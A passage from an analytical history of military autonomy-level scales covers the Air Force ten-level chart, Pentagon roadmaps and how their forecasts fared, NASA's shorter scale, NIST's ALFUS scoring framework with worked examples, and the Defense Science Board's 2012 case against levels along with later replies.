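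The detailed chart's headings also differ from those in the roadmaps. Its level 2 is a mission that can change during flight, while theirs is an aircraft that monitors its own health. Anyone who compares two published ACL ratings therefore needs to know which version each rater used.

Levels 5 to 10 on the roadmaps' charts all describe groups of aircraft, so a single aircraft can't rank above level 4. In the late 1980s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, flew an uncrewed aircraft called Condor from takeoff to landing without human intervention. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) calls that flight "fully autonomous", but adds that Condor's autonomy was limited to managing its backup systems and alternate runways. Condor would rank near the bottom of the scale, even though the top level's label also contains the words "fully autonomous".

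None of the ten labels mentions weapons. Adding missiles to Predator, a reconnaissance drone that US forces began using for strikes in 2001, would not move it up the scale. A lone drone that chose and bombed its own targets would rank no higher than 4, below three unarmed drones that coordinate a search. The scale suits engineers who want to track progress in flight control, but its numbers are almost useless to a lawyer. The Pentagon addressed weapons separately in 2002, setting a goal of defining security measures for "positive control" of armed drones by fiscal year 2008.

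### From a trend to a target

The chart in the 2002 roadmap has the ten levels on one axis and the years 1955 to 2025 on the other. It shows three existing aircraft: Predator, the small naval reconnaissance drone Pioneer, and Global Hawk, a large high-altitude reconnaissance jet. It also shows three aircraft then in development: a combat aircraft for the Air Force, another for the Navy, and the Army's armed robot helicopter, UCAR. Plotting both groups together under the title "Autonomous Control Level Trend" made the levels developers hoped to reach look like a continuation of those engineers had already achieved.

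The passage that introduces the chart does not give an autonomy level for any aircraft. The same document's table of 16 dated capabilities also omits autonomy, though it forecasts, for example, that drones could map sea mines in the surf in real time by 2016. The ten priority goals, each with a responsible office and a due date, include a combat aircraft, a new engine and a lower accident rate, but no autonomy level. The chart therefore implied a schedule for autonomy that no office had promised to meet.

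By 2005 the directors of the services' research laboratories had adopted the scale, and that year's roadmap put Predator at about level 2. Global Hawk and DarkStar, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, had come "almost to Level 3". The combat aircraft, by then a joint program called J-UCAS, was to demonstrate at least level 6. The new charts have the word "goal" beside J-UCAS and the Army's helicopter. According to an appendix, research on teams of aircraft would take them from level 2 to level 6.

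At this point the scale became a development plan, used to identify a gap and propose spending to close it as well as to describe how Global Hawk differed from Predator. The plan treated the levels as successive stages, although an aircraft can share a search with another aircraft without being able to replan its own path around a storm.

The roadmap's use of the scale was also inconsistent with its text. The roadmap presents Global Hawk and Predator as examples of opposite approaches, the first relying on onboard computers and the second on a pilot connected by a data link, yet the scale puts them less than one level apart. The appendix recommends "distributed control technologies for swarming" as part of the work needed to reach level 6, but the chart a few pages later puts distributed control at level 8 and swarms at level 10.

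For the 2005 roadmap, the services and agencies reported about $2.55 billion in research funding. Control technologies, including autonomy, received about $354 million of it, less than half the $747 million that went to weapons and targeting.

### Different plans in different services

The services used the same autonomy scale but had different goals for autonomy. In 2002 the Air Force and the Navy were developing separate combat aircraft to attack enemy air defenses, and the Navy planned for its version to enter service in 2016. The Army wanted robot helicopters that could find, identify and attack targets together, and planned to demonstrate them in 2007–08. This was among the most ambitious timetables for teamwork, although the Army's helicopter existed only as a design.

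The laboratories' budgets in the 2005 roadmap show a similar difference. The Army planned to spend $35.7 million by fiscal year 2007 on uncrewed aircraft that collaborate. The Air Force laboratory allotted $19.3 million over six years to control shared among several aircraft, which belongs to the upper levels of the ten-level scale it had invented, and planned to have it ready for a realistic prototype test in 2012. It allotted almost four times as much, $74.3 million, to health management and adaptive control, which correspond to levels 2 and 3.

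According to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* (2007), the Air Force laboratory aimed to have one person supervise several aircraft, which would sharply cut the number of operators per vehicle. The Army's laboratory was working on teams of soldiers and ground robots. The Navy's undersea work was concerned with mines, and the department's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009) lists vehicles that hunt for mines semi-autonomously, followed by others that destroy them autonomously. Six levels of group behavior are of little use for a robot that works alone on the seabed.

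### NASA's shorter scale

In the mid-2000s, NASA was studying remotely operated aircraft that could stay at high altitude for days or weeks, for work such as observing the atmosphere. Its researchers found the Air Force scale too long and its distinctions too fine for these aircraft, so they wrote a simpler one with six levels, numbered 0 to 5. In order, the levels are remote control, simple automation, remote operation, highly automated flight, full autonomy and collaborative operations.

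NASA had reduced the Air Force's six levels of group behavior to one, leaving most of the scale to describe how much of a long flight a crew would have to manage, which mattered more to its own program. A research aircraft circling over an ocean has no tactical goals to revise, but it may need operators on duty around the clock for a week, and the cost of staffing it can decide whether the flight is worthwhile.

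NASA's shorter scale was easier to apply, because two evaluators are more likely to agree on "simple automation" than on the boundary between group tactical replanning and group tactical goals. It was also worse at showing gradual progress. A laboratory could work for years on collaboration between aircraft without leaving the top level, while Clough's scale was meant to show managers that kind of progress.

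### Roadmaps without the ten levels

The 2007 roadmap was the first to combine aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels in one plan. Its list of figures includes no successor to the trend chart, and its section on autonomy has no numbered levels. It calls cooperation among vehicles an important aim, but describes adaptability and learning from experience as "still at early stages". It describes getting vehicles to recognize and respond to objects in their path as the most pressing technical challenge. A ground robot that could not tell a wall of grass from a wall of granite might stop unnecessarily at the grass or drive into the granite.

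That was a more modest view of the state of the art than the chart of two years earlier, which ended in fully autonomous swarms, and a more useful guide to what engineers should fix first. The ACL scale has no level for avoiding a wall. The nearest label, replanning a route, requires the vehicle to have already identified what is in its way.

The 2009 roadmap replaced the ten levels with three broad stages: teleoperation, semi-autonomy and full autonomy. Planners tied these to endurance, reasoning that a machine that needs less help can work alone for longer. They thought it entirely feasible that missions would lengthen from hours to months within 25 years, which would require machines that diagnose and repair themselves. Operators would stop using joysticks and eventually give orders in ordinary language, and one person would monitor several vehicles. The discussion sets no year for semi-autonomy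 or full autonomy.

The *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* returned to numbers, with four levels:

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human operated | A person makes all the decisions, though the system may report what it senses |
| 2 | Human delegated | The system performs functions such as engine control when a person switches them on |
| 3 | Human supervised | Person and system can both start actions, but the system must stay within its assigned tasks |
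| 4 | Fully autonomous | The system turns a person's goals into tasks and carries them out without further interaction |

Like the 1978 scale, these levels are based on the person's role rather than the aircraft's sophistication. Predator would probably be at level 2 with its autopilot on, and Global Hawk at level 3, since it follows a stored flight plan while a crew watches. J-UCAS might also have been at level 3, with a person supervising the whole group of aircraft. A single drone could now reach the top level, whereas the ten-level scale had reserved its top level for swarms.

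Level 4 still allows a person to change the goals or step in during an emergency, though perhaps after a long delay, so it is closer to NIST's meaning of "fully autonomous" than to Scharre and Horowitz's, under which people cannot intervene. Level 2, like the 1978 list, assumes that the person and the automation take turns, so it leaves out shared control. The four levels were easy to remember, but the Defense Science Board's criticism a year later applied to them as well as to longer scales.

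### Forecast and outcome

The clearest forecasts in the 2002 roadmap are about aircraft and demonstrations. Most of them failed or arrived late.

| Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two X-45s, the Air Force's experimental combat aircraft, fly in formation | Summer 2003 | Two flew a coordinated mission in August 2004 |
| Army robot helicopters attack targets as a team | 2007–08 | The Army withdrew before any helicopter flew |
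| A combat aircraft is ready for possible fielding | Fiscal year 2010 | The Pentagon ended the joint program in 2006 |
| Uncrewed aircraft the size of an F-16 fly combat missions | 2012, "probably" | The Navy's X-47B was flying, but only as a demonstrator |
| The Navy's combat aircraft enters service | 2016 | The Navy turned its program toward a refueling tanker |

Budgets and changing priorities explain much of this, so the failures are weak evidence about the technology. The X-47B landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and refueled in flight in 2015, both hard tasks for a pilot. Prototypes of the Air Force's uncrewed fighters did not fly until 2025.

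The planners also expected autonomy to follow from faster computers. In 2002 they projected that terahertz processors would be on sale between 2015 and 2020, but ordinary processors still run at a few gigahertz. The 2005 roadmap used a better measure, instructions per second. It estimated human capability at 100 trillion and expected a processor of that speed to cost about $10,000 by 2030. Graphics processors that cost less than that already perform roughly as many simple arithmetic operations per second, although these are not the same as instructions. The combat aircraft did not arrive early even though, by that measure, the computing power did.

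It is much harder to say whether aircraft reached the levels on schedule. The text of the 2005 roadmap gives no year for level 6, so readers have to estimate one from the position of a label on a chart. There is also no agreed test for whether aircraft have reached it. In February 2005, two X-45s flew a simulated attack in which they worked out which of them was better placed to strike a radar site, and a pilot on the ground then approved the attack. If level 6, group tactical replanning, means that aircraft change their plan together when a new target appears, the X-45s reached it in the year the roadmap listed it as a goal. If it means that a group can do so reliably against a real enemy, their flight on a test range fell far short.

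Higher levels are no easier to check. In October 2016 Navy jets released 103 tiny Perdix drones, which flew as a swarm without a leader. This matched the label of level 8, distributed control. But each Perdix was far simpler than Global Hawk, which the planners had put below level 3. A swarm can tolerate losing several drones, so each one has less need to diagnose its own faults or adapt to damage. The swarm's designers could skip the lower levels, so reaching level 8 did not show that anyone had completed levels 2 to 4.

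Forecasts that named a specific task were easier to judge. DARPA measured progress by how well vehicles handled harder missions and more complicated surroundings, two factors that NIST was then building into its own framework, ALFUS. In DARPA's 2005 Grand Challenge, driverless vehicles had ten hours to cover 132 miles of desert road, and four succeeded. In the 2007 roadmap, the next test was scheduled for that November and required vehicles to drive 60 miles in urban traffic in under six hours. A car from Carnegie Mellon University won in a little over four hours.

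## NIST's Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, 2003 to 2008

The Pentagon's ten control levels rated an aircraft without stating the assumed mission or weather. NIST tried to include both in its Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework, which grades a machine on mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. NIST justified looking beyond human independence with the example of a washing machine, which needs no human help during a cycle but is not considered highly autonomous.

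### The working group

On 18 July 2003, staff from more than 20 military and civilian organizations met at NIST to describe their robots and how they measured them. Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories took part over the following years, as did DARPA, NASA, and the Energy and Transportation Departments. Bruce Clough, who had explained the Air Force's scale in 2002, also contributed. Boeing, Lockheed Martin and other companies joined through the government programs they worked on. NIST and the Department of Homeland Security paid for the work, with some early money from the Army Research Laboratory.

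At first the group admitted only government staff and their contractors, to find out quickly whether the idea was feasible. In 2004 it brought in the contractors building the Army's Future Combat Systems, and later it opened the workshops to anyone in the field.

Among military users, decision makers needed an easy way to state how much autonomy they expected from a robot, while developers and testers needed enough detail to check whether a robot had it. The group therefore planned a short summary scale on top of a long list of metrics. It published its vocabulary in January 2004 and its model in December 2007, after 17 workshops.

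The group changed "environmental difficulty" to "environmental complexity" because participants found "difficulty" too subjective. It changed "human-robot interaction" to "human independence" so that a higher score would mean more autonomy on every axis.

### Contextual autonomous capability

NIST defines autonomy as a machine's own ability to sense, perceive, analyze, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve the goals people assign to it. It measures that ability as contextual autonomous capability, which consists of the missions a system can perform, the environments in which it can perform them, and how much independence from humans people can allow it in performing them.

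At the first workshop, "level of autonomy" covered all three axes, but the group later used the term only for human independence. Workshop participants asked whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous robot. Under the final definition, it might, since neither needs an operator, even though their missions and surroundings are very different. NIST concluded that comparisons between different programs "might or might not be feasible".

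| Axis | Main metrics | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Subtasks and decisions, collaboration, planning, situation awareness | More layers of subtasks, more knowledge and precision, teamwork, replanning during the mission |
| Environmental complexity | Share of possible moves that work, rate of change, how well the robot can recognize what is around it | Fewer workable moves, faster or less predictable change, poorer visibility |
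| Human independence | Time people spend intervening, share of the plan they prepare, level at which they give orders, their workload, who starts communication | Less human time and planning, broader orders, a robot that contacts the right person by itself |

Mission complexity is usually higher for a team than for a single robot, but a single robot that must pick out one person in a large city also has a complex mission.

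NIST measures human independence by ranking the operator's orders in seven steps, from moving individual motors, through choosing a route and setting tactical goals, to assigning a whole mission. It grades communication on another seven-step scale. At the bottom, the robot relies on people to decide what to communicate; in the middle, it asks the operator for approval; and at the top, it works out whom to contact and negotiates with them. The group also considered using the ten levels of 1978 as a metric called "robotic independence", but left this for further study.

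The framework rates the environment mainly by its solution ratio, which is the number of moves a robot could make divided by the number that would serve its task. In the middle of a flat, empty field every move works, so the ratio is 1. If only 2 of 12 possible headings avoid the rubble, the ratio is 6, and if none does, it is infinite. A railway and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, although the tunnel is much harder to drive through, so NIST added a rating for the difficulty of the move itself. A bridge only 5 percent wider than the robot is rated "highly restrictive". The framework's summary table inverts the ratio, so a low figure there means a hard environment.

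### From subtasks to a score

A tester first picks the metrics that apply to the mission and weights each one. The tester then breaks the mission into subtasks, and those into smaller ones, until they are simple enough to grade, and scores each of the smallest subtasks on each metric. Weighted averages of these scores give a score for each subtask, then for the larger task it belongs to, and finally for the mission. The tester does this separately for each axis.

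NIST illustrated the arithmetic with a software tool and a route reconnaissance mission. One subtask, moving to a position at a safe distance, scored 6 and 8 on two mission metrics weighted 1 and 1.2. The tool calculated the subtask's score as (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

This formula divides by the number of metrics instead of the sum of the weights, so a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11 on a ten-point scale. Dividing by 2.2, the sum of the weights, gives 7.1 for the subtask in the example and keeps every result on the scale. NIST left open whether weights should add up to a fixed number. It also told testers that they could use only 0 and 1 as weights for metrics and only 1 for tasks until it had guidelines, but its own example doesn't follow this rule.

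An average can also be the wrong tool. A robot that perceives its surroundings poorly cannot carry out complex tactics, however well it scores on tactics, so NIST suggested using the lower of the two scores in such cases. Huang, in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, a slide presentation by the NIST engineer who edited the framework, compares three ways to combine the metrics for mission complexity:

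- Adding them all up is simple, but a respectable total may hide a robot that responds far too slowly.
- Taking the lowest score gives assurance on every metric, at the price of a robot that is expensive to develop.
- A hybrid would group the metrics under observing, orienting, deciding and acting, add them up within each group, and take the lowest group.

The hybrid, whose description Huang ended with a question mark, looks the most sensible for a weapon because good planning cannot make up for poor target recognition.

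### The short scale

The summary scale, which NIST called the executive model, runs from 0 to 10. It describes each axis in bands.

| Level | Mission | Environment | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |
| 1–3 | Single skills | Static and simple, with low risks | Decides and sets waypoints, busy 66–95% of the time |
| 4–6 | Tasks for one vehicle, limited replanning | Changing but simple | Approves decisions and sets tactical goals, busy 36–65% of the time |
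| 7–9 | Team missions, much replanning | Fast-changing, complex and hostile | Sets strategic goals, busy 6–35% of the time |
| 10 | Missions for teams of teams, at human level | The hardest | Almost none |

Program managers would use the short scale early on to state their requirements, and testers would later use the detailed metrics to check whether the system met them. The bands connect the scale to the metrics, since each band summarizes the metrics below it. But NIST left the table's last column, which should define the level itself, blank for each program to fill in.

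An appendix offers one way to combine the axes into a single level, by scoring each axis from 0 to 3 and adding the scores. A mission score of 3, an environment score of 0 and an independence score of 2 make level 5, as do scores of 2, 2 and 1. The highest sum is 9, and level 10 is a separate, ultimate goal. NIST called the method a hypothesis. It assumes that a step on one axis is worth as much as a step on another. NIST also reported a general consensus that a single number was too simple.

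NIST also tried defining levels of human independence directly, by how the person and the machine divide the work. The person does everything at the lowest level, most of the work at the next, about half in the middle, and less than half above that, until the machine does everything at the top. Programs could add levels in between. One of NIST's sample lists has eleven levels, and the Future Combat Systems contractors settled on five.

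The requirements Huang sketched for one robot are more informative than any of these levels. They specify 90 percent success, human intervention 20 percent of the time, one operator per vehicle, six months of operator training, and tolerance of communication gaps of up to 20 seconds. A contractor can build to those figures, and a tester can check them, without agreeing on the robot's autonomy level.

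### One robot on a road and in a damaged town

Suppose a small ground robot makes two trips to carry medical supplies to an aid post, the first along an open road and the second through a shell-damaged town. Each trip has two subtasks, travel and delivery. The tester scores each metric from 0 to 10, with higher scores for harder missions, harder environments and less human help, and gives every metric and subtask a weight of 1.

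In the town, the operator has to intervene for 36 of the 60 minutes of travel, or 60 percent, and prepares 80 percent of the travel plan. On a linear scale where constant help scores 0 and no help scores 10, those figures give 4 and 2, so human independence for that subtask is 3. NIST had no finished formula for the other two axes, so the tester has to judge them. The results might look like this:

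| Trip | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road: travel | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Road: delivery | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| **Road: whole mission** | **3** | **2** | **9** |
| Town: travel | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Town: delivery | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| **Town: whole mission** | **6** | **8** | **4** |

The robot needs much more help in the town but handles a much harder job there. Whether it counts as more or less capable in the town depends on the weights given to the three axes. The scores below are divided by the sum of the weights.

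| Weights (mission, environment, independence) | Road | Town |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 4.67 | 6.00 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 5.75 | 5.50 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2.50 | 7.00 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 9.00 | 4.00 |

The town trip scores higher with equal weights, but the road trip scores higher when the weight of human independence is doubled. If mission and environment split the remaining weight equally, the order reverses once human independence has more than about 47 percent of the total. The last row is what NIST calls the level of autonomy. It would matter most to an operator planning a shift, because it shows how busy the robot will keep them.

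The appendix method gives a different result. Its bands convert the road scores to 1 + 1 + 3, or level 5, and the town scores to 2 + 3 + 2, or level 7. If the operator had helped slightly more in the town, reducing the human independence score from 4 to 3, that score would have fallen into a lower band and the town trip would have been level 6.

The tester must also decide whether to count the rubble twice. Rubble raises the environment score, and it also forces the robot to replan, which counts as mission complexity. But the robot delivers the same supplies on both trips, so mission complexity could arguably stay at 3. In that case, the town's score with equal weights would fall from 6.00 to 5.00, barely above the road's.

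Averaging subtasks creates a more serious problem with armed robots. Suppose a patrol has ten subtasks, and the robot scores 9 for human independence on nine of them. If a person fires the weapon, the tenth subtask scores 1 and the average is 8.2. If the robot fires as independently as it drives, the average is 9.0. Transferring control of the weapon from a person to the robot is the most important change anyone could make to this machine, but it raises the score by only 0.8 because firing counts the same as turning at a junction. NIST recognized that some tasks are more critical than others, but its interim rule still gave them all a weight of 1. The mission metrics include "lethality" only as one of several functions that a mission may involve.

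### Gaps that NIST acknowledged

NIST itself described most of the framework's weaknesses. The scale for the solution ratio was "to be defined", and the group had not developed formulas for its long list of environmental factors. A tester might record the soil as clay, for example, but a light robot that crosses dry clay easily may be unable to cross it after hard rain. The group had not studied how much small changes in the inputs would affect a result, and it stopped updating its software tool until participants could agree on the metrics.

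Some scores depend on the evaluator. NIST warned that evaluators may see different aspects of an operator's workload, which also varies with training, experience and physical condition. It considered counting screens or mouse clicks, or measuring how long an operator could look away. Any of these would be more consistent than ratings of "low, medium or high", but an operator making a difficult decision with one screen may have a heavier workload than an idle operator with three.

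The axes also overlap. Some participants wanted to merge the mission and environment axes because every mission takes place in an environment. The group kept them apart because it thought three axes described autonomy best. It could not agree on whether a mission's complexity changes when a person does more of it. One side argued that people and machines break a mission down differently, and the other argued that its requirements are the same whoever does it.

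Environmental complexity also depends on the robot. A large vehicle can cross a ditch that stops a small one, but the small one can use a bridge too narrow for the large one. The group considered adding a fourth axis for the machine itself, which would cover features such as a faster processor or a longer arm, but did not. It also asked whether rating a whole robot would require testers to break down every mission in every environment, which it said would take "an enormous amount of effort".

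NIST suggested that the steps between low levels, where the technology existed, should be roughly similar in size, but it expected "significant leaps" at the high levels.

### The move to SAE and later use

In January 2008 the group joined SAE, an engineering standards organization, as its committee on performance measures for unmanned systems. That October NIST published an expanded vocabulary with terms for search and rescue and for manufacturing. In 2009 the Pentagon canceled Future Combat Systems, the program the group had set out to serve first.

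ALFUS's vocabulary was more widely adopted than its scoring method. The standards organization ASTM International adopted or drew heavily on the vocabulary in standards for search and rescue robots, uncrewed aircraft and undersea vehicles. SAE International's *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2013) made it a recommended practice for the industry. That document defines terms but does not prescribe a way to calculate an autonomy level. SAE reaffirmed it in 2019 and "stabilized" it in June 2025, a status for standards that SAE does not expect to revise.

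Researchers have used the three axes more selectively. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), a guide to testing small drones underground and indoors, gives each drone a score on every axis and a combined score. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) describes a way to convert a robot's measured independence into a position on the ALFUS human independence axis. Both keep the separate axis scores, the part of the framework that holds up best in the aid post example. Other papers mention ALFUS mainly as background. *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2024) reviews it as a more specific alternative to the loop terms, which the paper describes as too general for systems with many technical parts.

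*Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (2019), a paper on software that generates policies for military missions, presents the appendix formula, the sum of three scores each from 0 to 3, as the way to obtain an ALFUS level, although NIST had offered it only as a hypothesis. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) warns that levels defined for one setting may not map clearly onto another. It finds that no framework has been universally adopted and advises writers to state which one they are using. Writers using ALFUS also need to state whether their number is a level of human independence, a weighted average or a sum.

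## The Defense Science Board's case against levels, 2012, and the replies

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had set up a task force of twelve people, three of them retired generals or admirals, to find ways for the armed forces to use more autonomy. Four years after NIST published its framework, the co-chairs' briefing, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), began its recommendations with "Abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". The full report followed that July. Some steps in its argument are much stronger than others.

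### From levels to brittle designs

The board counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, whether it lands an aircraft or sorts photographs. Under this definition, autonomy belongs to particular tasks within a mission. The board wrote that there is "no value without context". Landing software, for example, may be very useful on a crowded airfield but useless on a small drone that soldiers catch in a net.

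The board argued that level scales draw attention to the computer and hide its collaboration with people. A system moves up a scale when its computer does more, so a manager using one asks which function the machine should take on next. The board wanted managers to ask which combination of people and machines would accomplish the mission. Programmers who concentrate on the machine may also neglect the displays that let operators check that it is still pursuing their priorities, and operators don't trust a machine they can't check.

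The board also objected that scales imply separate steps and a single level for an entire mission. In practice, a drone can operate at several levels at once, and those levels can change during a flight. In the same minute, it may hold its altitude without help, propose a route for the crew to accept, and wait for permission to fire. An hour later, with its radio jammed, it may choose the route alone.

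The board thought the people who drew up roadmaps had misread Sheridan's levels as stages of development, each harder to build than the last, when he had meant them to describe how a person and a computer were interacting at a given moment. The heading of the 1978 table supports the board, since it restricts the table to a single decision. The board was a little careless about the taxonomy's history, however, crediting it to work for NASA and citing a 1992 book, although the Office of Naval Research had sponsored the original study.

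The board thought this misreading produced brittle designs, which perform well in the situations their designers expected but break down suddenly in others. Commanders then need extra people to fill the gaps and struggle to adapt the system to a new mission. The board also thought that talk of levels made commanders fear "unbounded autonomy", because a scale with "fully autonomous" at the top suggests that machines will one day act without limits.

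That fear is a harm only if it is mistaken. The board assured commanders that people supervise all autonomous systems to some degree, and that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. But nobody supervises a land mine after the unit that laid it has left, and a soldier who has lost radio contact, unlike a mine, can still notice that an order no longer makes sense. A commander who had read about Patriot's record in 2003 might reasonably have been cautious, but the task force treated reluctance as an obstacle because its assignment was to find opportunities to use autonomy "more aggressively".

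### Three views in place of a number

The board proposed replacing levels with an "autonomous systems reference framework". Designers would list the cognitive tasks a mission requires, decide whether a person, a computer or both should do each one, and then examine the result from three points of view.

The echelon view follows the chain of command. A pilot and a sensor operator control the vehicle and its camera, a section leader plans missions and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation and prepares for contingencies. The board found that the services had put most of their autonomy into the vehicle, while commanders often assigned dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand.

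The mission view considers autonomy over the course of a mission. Before takeoff, software can plan the route, and the crew can set limits on what it may decide alone. During the flight, the software can detect signs that the plan is out of date, and at the end it can land the aircraft and sort the pictures. Here too the services had concentrated on the routine flying in the middle.

The third view covers five trade-offs that can cancel the benefits of autonomy. The board compared autonomy to a balloon that expands what a system can do but bursts if designers neglect one of the trade-offs. The table applies each trade-off to the search for a truck carrying a rocket launcher.

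| Trade-off | Danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness: best performance or resilience | Brittleness | Software trained on summer pictures beats the analysts until it snows |
| Plans: efficiency or thoroughness | Persisting with the wrong plan | The drones complete their search of a road that a fallen bridge has closed |
| Impact: centralized or distributed action | High cost of coordination | Three crews divert their drones to the same truck |
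| Perspectives: local or global view | Too much data, slow decisions | An analyst studying one truck in close-up misses a convoy two roads away |
| Responsibility: short-term or long-term goals | Breakdown in collaboration | A drone keeps following the truck, as ordered, and runs out of fuel |

The table in the original is more reliable than the bullet list beside it, which swaps the explanations of impact and perspectives. The board also listed warning signs for each trade-off. For fitness, these were occasional surprising breakdowns, higher staffing or training costs than the developers promised, and a gradual rise in the cost of complexity.

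The framework gives a review panel better questions than "what level is it?". Before the Pentagon buys the software in the first row, the framework would prompt someone to ask how it performs in snow. But it offers no way to measure the answers. The board acknowledged that balancing fitness would require a formal measure of brittleness, and it presented the framework as a "candidate" and a starting point. Two panels could examine the same drone from all three points of view and disagree about whether its trade-offs are acceptable. The framework also can't rank two systems or show when a weapon needs special approval, so it could replace level scales in design work but not in law.

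### 170 people for one air patrol

The board reported that planners had expected to fly 20 "orbits" of Predator and similar drones, each of which keeps a drone on station around the clock. Commanders then wanted much broader coverage, and demand rose to 85 orbits. According to the board, this exceeded what the designers had provided for, and as a result it was not uncommon for one orbit to need 170 people. At that rate, 85 orbits would take 14,450 people, compared with 3,400 for 20.

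These numbers show that demand outgrew the design, but not that level scales contributed to the problem. The board gave no earlier staffing figure for comparison, and flying more patrols raises total staffing without obviously raising the number of people per patrol. Predator first flew in 1994, six years before the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote its ten levels, so the scale can't have shaped the original aircraft. It might have influenced later upgrades, but the board's argument against levels included no example of a program whose designers went wrong by following them.

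The figures support a narrower complaint about measuring progress by advances in flight control. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. Software that replaced both the pilot and the sensor operator on a patrol would therefore save eight or nine people out of 170, or about 5 percent. Most of the others maintain aircraft, handle communications or study the video. An aircraft could climb several steps on the Air Force scale with little change in the size of its workforce.

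Predator's video is another example. The board reported that collecting more data had required 30 percent more analysts, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. Software that sorts images might have helped more than better flight software, but none of the ten labels on the Air Force scale accounts for it.

The board also estimated that automating takeoff and landing could save 30 percent of Predator's operating costs. The harm in this example came from too little automation, and DARPA's Condor had already demonstrated automated takeoff and landing in the 1980s. The Air Force may have neglected automated landing because its scale has no label for landing, but its preference for trained pilots at the controls is at least as likely an explanation.

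The board cited research on friendly fire, including Hawley's work on Patriot, to support its claim that more autonomous platforms create new ways to fail. But Hawley traced Patriot's automatic mode to software for an older missile defense system, and nobody had adopted it to reach a higher level of autonomy. The board also said uncrewed systems had trouble because the services had rushed them to war without enough training or support, often without formal testing, and because acquisition officials were used to buying vehicles rather than software. Each of these problems would have produced brittle systems even without a scale of autonomy levels.

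### Which scales the argument reaches

The board's argument applies best to the Pentagon roadmaps, whose trend charts gave each aircraft one number and left out the crew. The Perdix swarm later supported the board's objection to treating levels as stages, because it skipped the lower ones.

An autonomy profile already allows a system to be at several levels at once, and a designer can write a separate profile for each phase of a mission. The section of the report that rejects levels names only Sheridan's scale, although Sheridan had helped publish the model of separate stages twelve years earlier.

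The board's alternative to separate steps doesn't rule out profiles either. It described autonomy as a continuum, running from human control of every decision to machines that perform many functions under high-level supervision. But a continuum is still a single line. If flying, navigating and firing each divide the work differently between human and machine, the aircraft has three positions on the line and no overall position. The most sensible reading is that each function has its own continuum, and a profile roughly records the position on each.

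Discrete levels can also be accurate. A missile launcher, for example, either waits for approval or it doesn't. Levels mislead more for functions such as image analysis, where software may outline shapes, suggest labels, report varying degrees of confidence, and give good or bad explanations of its output.

The board's point about teamwork is a stronger objection to profiles. Suppose two drones with identical profiles both track the truck automatically. One alerts its operator whenever it loses sight of the truck, and the other switches to the next similar vehicle without an alert. Only the first operator is likely to notice that the drone is following the wrong truck. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's experiments, people performed worse when two jobs had very different levels, which also suggests that a list of separate settings leaves out how the jobs affect each other.

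The board's criticism applies to the single summary level in NIST's ALFUS framework, but largely not to its separate axis scores. The mission and environment axes meet the demand for context, and the framework accounts for people by measuring the operator's workload. However, a robot's independence score goes up whenever people do less, whether or not that helps the mission, and testers who average the subtasks return to one number for the whole mission.

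### Allies with different remedies

Scharre reached a similar conclusion in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, published in War on the Rocks. He gave up on a unified scale and presented the three dimensions that he and Horowitz also used: the human's role, the machine's complexity and the type of decision. He attributed the board's decision to the rarity of agreement between different writers' levels, but that was only part of its reasoning. The board complained that the services were wasting time and money on competing definitions, but it would also have objected to a single scale that everyone accepted.

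Scharre argued that the dimensions are independent, so a cleverer machine need not take over more tasks. A thermostat runs without supervision while its owner is out, yet it still controls only the heating. He called "full autonomy" a meaningless term and proposed asking whether a machine has "operationally-relevant autonomy", meaning enough to do a particular job. He thought large drones such as Global Hawk already met this standard because they could take off, land and fly between points on command. Ground vehicles could follow a leader in a convoy but could not yet find their way through cluttered places without a communications link.

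This answers a commander's question better than a level does, though "enough" depends on how much risk the commander accepts. Scharre also kept more of the old approach than he suggested, because his first dimension, whether the human is in, on or out of the loop, is a three-step level scale. He applied it to one task at a time, as in the 1978 table.

Johnson and colleagues went further, proposing that designers begin not with levels but with interdependence, the ways in which people and machines rely on each other during a task. They observed that research on cooperation between people and robots, from supervisory control to adjustable autonomy, used levels both to benchmark machines and to divide tasks. They call their alternative coactive design.

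In the truck example, a designer using levels might ask whether the drone or the operator should do the tracking, while a coactive designer would ask what each could contribute. The drone is better at holding the camera steady, but the operator may notice a side road and guess where the truck will leave the trees. The drone must therefore show when it is losing the target, behave predictably while the truck is hidden, and accept a hint about where to look. Engineers can build and test these requirements, but they could not derive them from a statement that tracking is at level 4.

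The method's drawback is that it needs a lot of information. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, noted that it requires data on what each party can do and on the planned workflow. An engineer with a prototype can collect this data, but an official drawing up a 25-year plan does not have it.

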